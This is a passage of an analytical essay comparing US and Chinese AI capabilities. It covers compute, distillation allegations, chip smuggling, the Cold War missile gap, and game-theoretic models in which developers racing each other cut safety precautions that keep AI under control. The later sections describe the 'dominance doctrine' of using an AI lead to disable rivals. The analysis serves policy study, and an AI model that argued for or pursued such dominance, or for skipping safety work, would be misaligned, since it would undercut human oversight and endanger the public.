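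China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in the latest year covered by Stanford HAI, up from 51.1 percent in 2023. That was about nine times as many as the United States installed. This shows that Chinese factories automate quickly, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and don't need AI to do it.

Revenue shows nearly the opposite. Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Paying customers are a better sign of business adoption than surveys in which a firm counts as a user because one employee tried a chatbot. But revenue understates the use of cheap Chinese models, and a company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

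Download counts include some of that free use. Hugging Face reports growing adoption of open-weight models that need little compute, an area where Chinese developers are strong. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Kimi K3 and other Chinese models have been making inroads in the United States. Worldwide downloads show which models interest developers but don't measure how much work the models do, because one copy may serve a million people, while an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times for a test.

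### Military use

Some American military contracts are public. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though actual spending may be much lower. Contract records also provide little information about deployment, since software for drafting reports and software for choosing targets can both be listed as AI.

China's 2026 five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, and its armed forces paraded uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines through Beijing in September 2025. A parade cannot show how many units have these machines, how autonomous they are, or whether they still work when an enemy jams their radio links.

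Neither government publishes a total for military AI that includes secret programmes, and armed forces often buy AI as one part of an aircraft or a radar. National compute totals do not help much, because an army can run a capable model on a small number of chips and both armies can download the same open-weight models. They also need good battlefield data, tested weapons and officers who know when to distrust the software, none of which they can download. Too little is public about these for anyone outside the two governments to say with confidence which country is ahead.

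### Why seven times the compute gives a lead of months

Suppose a company trains the world's best model today, and a follower has R times less compute. The follower's compute grows by a factor g each year. Meanwhile, researchers find more efficient methods, so the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor a each year. After t years the follower has g^t times its original compute and needs a^t times less than the leader did. It catches up when

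(a × g)^t = R, or t = ln R / ln(a × g).

Epoch's shares give an R of about 7.2. Stanford HAI finds that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which can serve as a guess for g. Estimates of a vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a standard estimate of about 3, which is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. The post's own estimate, for models from 2023 to 2025 and including later training stages, is 16 to 60.

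| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag if the follower's compute stays flat | Lag if it grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 22 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 4 months |

The lags in the lower two rows roughly match those found in tests. The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so doubling the American advantage would add only two to four months if the follower's compute kept growing.

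This is a rough estimate, because national totals are only loosely related to what the leading developers use. Epoch thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories. Much of it runs products such as search engines and systems that choose advertisements. With a ratio of 14, as between Colossus 2 and Horinger, every lag in the table would be about a third longer.

The high values of a are also uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them easily. The commenter expected that excluding these models would give a result similar to earlier estimates. If that is right, efficiency explains less of the short lag, and Chinese developers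 must be getting more help from other sources.

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. A Chinese developer does not need the world's largest data centre for a training run of that size.

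Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, most of which fail, and figures for the final training run leave those experiments out. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the final run of DeepSeek's V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours, which about 2,000 chips could supply in two months. That many chips is a tiny part of China's stock, but DeepSeek needed far more than one run to work out how to build the model.

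Some discoveries also require large experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes methods that save compute at any scale from those that do so only in large models. According to Epoch, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency at large scale, but some scale-dependent methods help small models little or even harm them. A laboratory short of chips might discard such a method after a small trial, but could easily adopt it once a rival with more chips had published it.

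Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Chinese developers publish many of their own methods and models. Published research therefore narrows the gap without anyone breaking a rule. American companies now disclose less. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

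The lag also does not reflect some effects of scarce compute. Lawfare cites a Chinese blogger's report that DeepSeek left images out of V4 because of "constraints on computing power and cash". A developer can concentrate its chips on one good text model and stay close in text tests while offering fewer features and serving fewer customers.

### Distillation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the activity through network addresses, account data and, in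 some cases, information from other companies.

The accused developers used Claude very differently. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says DeepSeek asked Claude to grade some answers and to write out the reasoning behind other, finished answers, which could then serve as training examples. MiniMax concentrated on programming, and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

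Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on such copying. The numbers are better evidence that copying happened than that it mattered so much. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, yet it built one of China's strongest models, while MiniMax, with most of the traffic, did not build the strongest. A small number of well-chosen answers may still be worth more than millions of ordinary ones. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because if copying explains Chinese progress, that progress does not weaken its case for export controls.

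None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The American government made similar accusations later, in September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop reports that the agencies considered distillation a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

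China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson says that distillation is a common and neutral technique and that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and often legitimate. It objects to fake accounts and breaches of its terms, which the ministry's defence of the technique does not address.

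Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an argument by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that abilities gained through distillation may not last as companies get better at blocking it. If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as the defences improve. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 five months after Anthropic's announcement is weak evidence against him, because Moonshot may have collected answers before Anthropic caught it. Bessent's conclusion assumes that Chinese companies only distil, but a developer could catch up by copying and then pull ahead with a discovery of its own.

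### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have obtained most of its AI compute illegally.

Epoch reached the estimate in two ways. The first was to add up the diverted chips reported in indictments and the press, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust for false reports, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. The second was to multiply the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. This agreement is encouraging, but the methods use some of the same cases, and the proportion of smuggling that gets detected is largely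 a guess, anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Other evidence suggests that the trade is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

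By the formula above, losing a third of its compute would have put China only one or two months further behind. Smuggling has a larger effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve, because that number rises roughly in line with the number of chips. Epoch's figure also leaves out rented chips abroad, which Chinese companies can generally use legally. Smuggled chips add about 50% to what China buys legally or makes itself, so smuggling alone cannot explain the difference between Jake Sullivan's figures of four and forty percent.

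### Adoption and the best model

Those who put adoption first argue that good models spread much faster than firms change. A Chinese factory can use a model six months behind the frontier today, but may need years to rebuild its production line around it. They therefore expect a country with slightly worse models to gain more if its firms change faster. Cheap open-weight models help, they say, because a factory can adapt them without a foreign supplier's permission. On these measures, China leads in robot installations and the United States in revenue.

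The main reply is that the best models may speed up AI research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If such help doubled the pace of research at an American company but not at its Chinese rival, the American company would make a year's worth of ordinary progress in six months. The rival would fall behind by another six months' worth, which no number of factory robots would make up for.

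The 26 percent does not show that research has doubled in speed, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it and leading a task does not necessarily mean finishing it sooner. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic but found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. A Chinese company would also get similar help once its models reached the same level, unless the American company had moved far ahead by then.

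If AI systems take over research, they will need chips to run as well as to do experiments, so a country could add researchers by adding chips. China's advantage in trained people would then matter less, and the American advantage in hardware would matter more.

### Which counts look ahead

Chip production is the best guide to the next few years, because factories and chipmaking machines take so long to build. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and even smuggling memory chips on a huge scale would not make Huawei's output competitive in 2028. Data centres under construction are a guide to a shorter period. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 has now. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned data centres because so little information was available.

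Counts of AI chips go out of date quickly because new computing capacity doubles every nine months, growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold in the last year make up about 60 percent of all those ever sold. A change in trade rules could therefore alter the Chinese total within a year or two. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. A war over Taiwan could change the totals even faster, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

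Investment predicts capability only if it turns into chips, experiments and skilled staff, and announced funds may never do so. Migration of researchers is a longer-range indicator, but its effects are slow and hard to measure. Counts of robots, patents and downloads mainly show what people have already built or chosen. Revenue does too, but it also pays for new data centres.

Even compute has been a better predictor of which country leads than of how large its lead is. The United States has had far more compute than China since 2022 and has kept the best models, but Chinese developers have come much closer. Anyone forecasting the lag from chip counts also has to guess how fast the compute needed for a given ability will fall, and current estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

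## The missile gap and other historical races

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies tried to forecast Soviet missile strength from factory floor space and test launches, much as analysts now use chips to forecast China's strength in AI. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later the same type of rocket put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The United States had done neither, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). That November a presidential committee under Rowan Gaither warned that Soviet missiles could threaten America's bombers on the ground by the end of 1959, and some of its secret conclusions leaked to the press. The expected difference between Soviet and American missile numbers became known as the missile gap.

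### What the agencies forecast

The first big forecast of Soviet ICBMs took its number from a mistaken forecast of Soviet bombers. In the mid-1950s the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s, partly because it assumed that a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA analysts checked the tail numbers in photographs and found some ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19, so the batches were of five. After Sputnik, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

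The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a set of papers by an analyst who had worked on the estimates, dates the highest forecast to December 1957. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, gives most of the later forecasts and the true number of Soviet missiles.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Air Force's own figure |
|---|---|---|
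| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | |

Fred Kaplan says the 500 missiles were forecast for slightly later, the end of 1961 or 1962. With either date, the forecasts were far too high. The February 1960 forecast was too high by a factor of 35 to 50, although it was for only 16 months ahead.

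Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy very few of their first ICBMs and to work on a smaller successor. The first model was an excellent space rocket but a clumsy weapon, because it could not hold its fuel for long and needed enormous support facilities. American analysts saw that the tests continued and inferred that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely. They found no launch sites outside the test range, but U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The analysts concluded that the Soviets might have deployed missiles despite the lack of firm evidence. By April 1960, a working group had evaluated about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range.

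Until January 1960, the agencies mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, and critics compared this with how many the United States *planned* to build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* calls this comparing apples and oranges. Most countries could build more weapons than they do, so this method would show a gap even between two equal rivals.

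### Who used the gap

In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned that the United States was rapidly approaching a "missile-lag period". In October 1960, as the Democratic candidate for president, he told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. According to a common story, he did not know he was wrong until he took office. *Of myths and missiles*, by Day, shows that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, had briefed him in July 1960. But Dulles could hardly have told him that there was no gap, because nine days later the agencies issued an estimate in which Dulles favoured a forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963.

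The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was its best argument for them. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's first ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Dulles had the claim investigated, and nobody could confirm it. Lanphier's sources may have been counting tests of shorter-range missiles. Symington, who hoped to become president, took the complaint to Eisenhower anyway. Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights.

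The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also reinforced the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The boast encouraged the United States to build more missiles, which made the real balance worse for him.

The Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had the opposite interest, and their estimates were the lowest. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took those estimates seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious. In June 1961 the two services expected only "a few" Soviet launchers. Their estimates were the closest to the truth, so anyone who ignored every interested party would have rejected the best estimate available.

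### What the photographs showed

In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. By September American intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

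The Office of the Historian's text of that estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also records 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The new evidence supported the agencies' earlier, roughly correct figure for these launchers, though the agencies had been wrong about the missiles that could hit the United States.

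According to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, the United States already had about 40 ICBMs in service. The missile gap was ten to one in America's favour. Better information also improved the forecasts. In September 1961 the agencies expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

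America nevertheless went on to build about 1,000 ICBMs. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali recounts that Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why they had to buy so many. The answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk being behind in four years if the Soviets suddenly started a major programme. In a taped conversation, McNamara called the missile gap a myth that had done the nation great harm, and Kennedy joked that he was one of the people who had spread it.

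The Soviet force did grow. An October 1963 estimate published by the Office of the Historian projected 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. Nobody knows how many the Soviets would have built if the Americans had stopped at a few hundred. The effect on American spending is also disputed. The missile programme continued after the error that had helped to justify it was corrected, but the error did not lead to ever-rising budgets. Wohlstetter (1974), a strategist who had warned in 1959 that American bombers were vulnerable, pointed out that budgets for strategic forces had fallen almost steadily since 1961.

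### The atomic bomb and the space race

Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. According to the Bulletin, Germany decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, when its experts thought a bomb would take three to four years. The American project used 0.4 percent of US economic output in 1944. Germany surrendered two months before the first American test, and the United States dropped the bomb on Japan instead. Einstein and Szilard later regretted their part in the bomb's development.

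But the Bulletin also says the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. A race that proves unnecessary can still have been a sensible precaution, since being wrong about Hitler could have meant defeat. It is harder to defend continuing at the same pace after the danger has passed. The project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies stole its secrets. The American monopoly lasted only until 1949 and did not bring lasting dominance over the Soviets. That is some evidence against expecting a decisive strategic advantage from a short lead, though an AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, might be able to design a better version of itself.

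In space, the Soviet Union was a real and close rival. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and the first person, Yuri Gagarin, in 1961, and the Americans landed the first people on the Moon in 1969. The Soviets also had failures that the public rarely heard about, including three failed Moon shots in a row. In 2017, Eric Schmidt asked for China's AI plan to have the effect of Sputnik, by which he meant more research and education. Bird and Bird credit the shock of 1957 with new science and engineering studies and financial aid for students, but also with new or faster funding for about a dozen nuclear weapons programmes at once.

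The missile gap and the space race began with the same Soviet rocket. Because the Soviets had built such a rocket first, Americans wrongly inferred that they would soon have hundreds. An outstanding Chinese model likewise shows that a Chinese company can build one, but it is little evidence of how many chips the country has to run it on or whether the armed forces can use it.

### Who applies the comparison to AI

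RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), by Christopher Mouton, an engineer at the think tank, takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which American leaders facing nuclear war worry that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to shelter in. Mouton lists an "artificial intelligence gap" among half a dozen modern successors. He accepts that none is as laughable as the original, and asks officials to work out which ones matter for national security. He does not say how they should do so, or whether the AI gap is one of them.

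The Bulletin's 2022 article groups warnings of an AI gap with earlier fears of a missile gap and a German atomic bomb. It advises American experts not to panic, because the United States and its allies dominated chips, high-impact research and talent. The lead in chips has lasted, but Chinese models have since come much closer to American ones, so the article's reassurance is weaker now than it was in 2022.

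Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, warned of a similar misjudgement without mentioning the missile gap. He told senators that exaggerated claims about AI and confusion about other countries' military progress were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion" (Shanahan 2023, *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*). He feared that the United States and China would rush untested systems into service. He firmly rejected the idea that the United States had lost the AI race, because China's army had the same trouble as the Pentagon in adopting AI widely. Although he thought China's strength was exaggerated, he asked for substantially more money for military AI and said that the United States could not risk slowing down.

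### How well the comparison fits

The missile gap comparison fits military AI best. Outsiders know about as little about the AI that the Chinese armed forces use as the CIA knew about Soviet launch sites in 1959. Khrushchev provoked the United States by exaggerating Soviet progress on missiles. The Bulletin cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily do something similar with AI, by faking progress and provoking its rivals into chasing something that does not exist.

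Raising the alarm also still brings rewards. *When it comes to military AI, there is no second place*, a 2024 opinion piece in Air Force Times, says China is already ahead "in many respects" and calls on Congress to fund the programmes needed to win. The Air Force made a similar argument in 1960.

For commercial models the comparison is much weaker. Anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, which provides better evidence than a satellite photograph of a launcher. Testers disagree about the lag by months, whereas the missile forecasts were wrong by a factor of dozens. The first independent test would expose a faked model. China's AI effort is also large and public, so nobody needs to infer its existence from floor space. China's aims for AI are harder to establish, and photographs did not settle the question of Soviet aims either. Fred Kaplan notes that even the CIA's sceptics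 kept their assumptions about Soviet aims while their own evidence lowered the estimates of Soviet bomber numbers.

Another difference is that most people think the United States is ahead. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the American intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" and said that it aims to displace the United States as leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. But the missile gap was also mostly a prediction. In 1958 Kennedy spoke of a dangerous period that was still approaching. The missile gap should therefore be compared with forecasts that China will overtake the United States. One such forecast, the headline that China would do so around 2025, was wrong, at least about the best models.

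Companies also do most of the spending on AI, whereas the government paid for missiles, so an inflated estimate of the Soviet arsenal could directly raise the Air Force's budget. Google and Microsoft buy chips mainly to serve customers, and would buy many of them even if China had no AI industry. A mistaken belief in an AI gap would therefore waste less public money than the missile gap did, unless it changed what the government buys, subsidizes or forbids.

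James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, rejects any comparison with arms races. He argues that AI is a software tool that dozens of private firms develop for profit. In earlier arms races people could count battleships or missiles, but AI has so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". If he is right, the AI gap may be harder to disprove than the missile gap was. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because nearly everyone agreed that launchers were what to count.

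### What a few cases can prove

The missile gap shows that experienced analysts can be badly wrong about a rival for years, even with secret evidence, outside advisers and written dissents, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. People who think the AI gap is exaggerated choose the missile gap as their example, and people who think it is a pressing danger can choose Sputnik instead.

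They can also point to underestimates. Wohlstetter argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet missile deployments for far longer than the roughly three years of the missile gap. The head of naval intelligence refused for many years to believe that the Soviets had set off an atomic bomb. The contemporary Time article *What About the Missile Gap?* cited such mistakes as a reason to take the gap seriously, since Soviet progress "has been underestimated before". The article was right about the earlier mistakes, but the missile gap did not exist.

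Three famous cases from the 1940s to the 1960s cannot show whether alarms about rivals are usually false. That would require collecting all such alarms, including the correct ones that nobody remembers because they caused no scandal. The three cases are more useful for suggesting questions to ask anyone who claims there is an AI gap, such as what evidence would change their mind. Air Force officers in 1960 had no good answer to that question, because whenever photographs of one area showed no missiles, they could say the missiles were somewhere else.

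## Models of what a lead is worth and what racing costs

A needless race in AI could do more harm than the missile gap did, because a developer in a hurry may skip the work that keeps its systems under control. Several researchers have modelled this danger mathematically. Their models show how much an argument for or against racing depends on how dangerous AI is and on what a lead is worth. The models cannot measure either quantity, because the modellers choose those numbers.

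### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

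A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the follower must make up for Δ by being less careful, so its own safety has to be below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, because that is roughly the probability that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore cuts corners and overtakes if

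s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. It chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For a lead of 0.2, it has these results:

| | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of disaster | 75% | 50% |
| Value to the follower of letting the leader win | 0.05 | 0.3 |
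| Value to the follower of overtaking | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The last two rows are equal because the leader is being as cautious as it can without letting the follower overtake. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety, and so would doubling the lead to 0.4. Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation. If the United States is ahead, then the more China dreads an American victory, the less cautious American developers can be without being overtaken. A policy that doubled the American lead but also doubled that dread would leave the world no safer.

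The numbers have no real units, so nobody can say whether an eight-month lead is 0.2 or 0.02. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that safety precautions always slow a team down, that the team with the highest score always wins, and that only the winner's precautions matter. They left out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. The teams in their model cannot sign agreements, watch each other over time or invest in a bigger lead. Leaving out investment in a lead matters most for the debate about China, because the formula shows the benefit of already having a lead but not the risks of racing to get one.

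### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when teams know more. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
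|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest, because a team that cannot tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. If both capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, as the second column shows.

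Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualified this result by adding luck. In their version, a team with a higher score is only more likely to win, and a number m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much more likely. When m is very large, the formula is again Δ/e. When m is smaller, cutting corners is less certain to help a team win, and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge even when enmity is high. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6, where a net lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

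AI development probably involves a good deal of luck, which favours openness. But neither of these models lets a team see what its rival is doing and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. The economists had companies in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

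Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms develop at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast. Keeping pace with safety research then means 5 percent growth and no danger. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms prefer to keep pace if racing carries more than about a 5 percent annual risk of disaster. But they may race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh found a middle range of risk in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. The racing equilibrium disappears only at higher levels of risk.

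In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. For example, a rival that had agreed to slow down might not have known about Mythos Preview during the six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

### When disaster is worse than losing

Some writers describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this conclusion by assuming that countries value a lead over rivals more than safety. Under that assumption, any country that pauses alone loses security, and competition pushes safety to the lowest workable level.

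*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the harm from a catastrophe vary. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure the researchers based on surveys of AI experts. A safe win is worth 1, total defeat 0, and a catastrophe −C, where a larger C means greater harm.

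Their formulas give these results for two equally strong states in a winner-take-all race where small advantages matter a lot.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Do the same as the rival |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, even if the rival races |

If the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the states are unequal, the leader can also pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

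A threshold of 1.6 is low if catastrophe means human extinction. Someone who thinks the gap between defeat and extinction is twice the gap between victory and defeat already has reason to pause if the rival will too. Each side then wants to pause only if the other does, so the obstacle is trust. Roussel and colleagues present their treatment of catastrophe as a departure from the 2013 model, but Armstrong and colleagues' measure of enmity can express the same preference. If C is 2 and the winner takes everything, enmity is one third.

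The model has only one round, treats each country as a single person and assumes that both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, but much of their evidence, including Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI, is from 2023 and 2024. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

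### The case for racing

The most ambitious argument for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine" and set out its steps. First, AI takes over AI research, and the leading country extends its lead. That country then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, or missile defences that make nuclear weapons useless. Finally, it stops every other country's AI programme by force or threat. For the missile defences, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

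The argument that a short lead could be decisive depends on AI research becoming much faster. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's progress six months later. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI speeds up research until ability doubles every month, the same six-month lag makes the leader 64 times as capable. This is why Aschenbrenner thought that in an intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

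Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China's lag could grow, because more compute allows more experiments and better models help to build their successors. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened export controls and stopped distillation. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

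Compute alone would probably not be enough for Anthropic's forecast to come true. If Chinese compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate of China's lag, an elevenfold advantage gives a lead of about 12 months when the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and about seven months when it falls 16-fold. The forecast therefore relies on less copying or on AI speeding up American research more than Chinese research. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says the effect on the pace of AI progress is less well understood.

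A more modest argument is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. The two-team model partly supports this argument. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader takes enough precautions to use up its whole lead, so its final score only ties with the follower's. Anthropic adds that a neck-and-neck race would pressure companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

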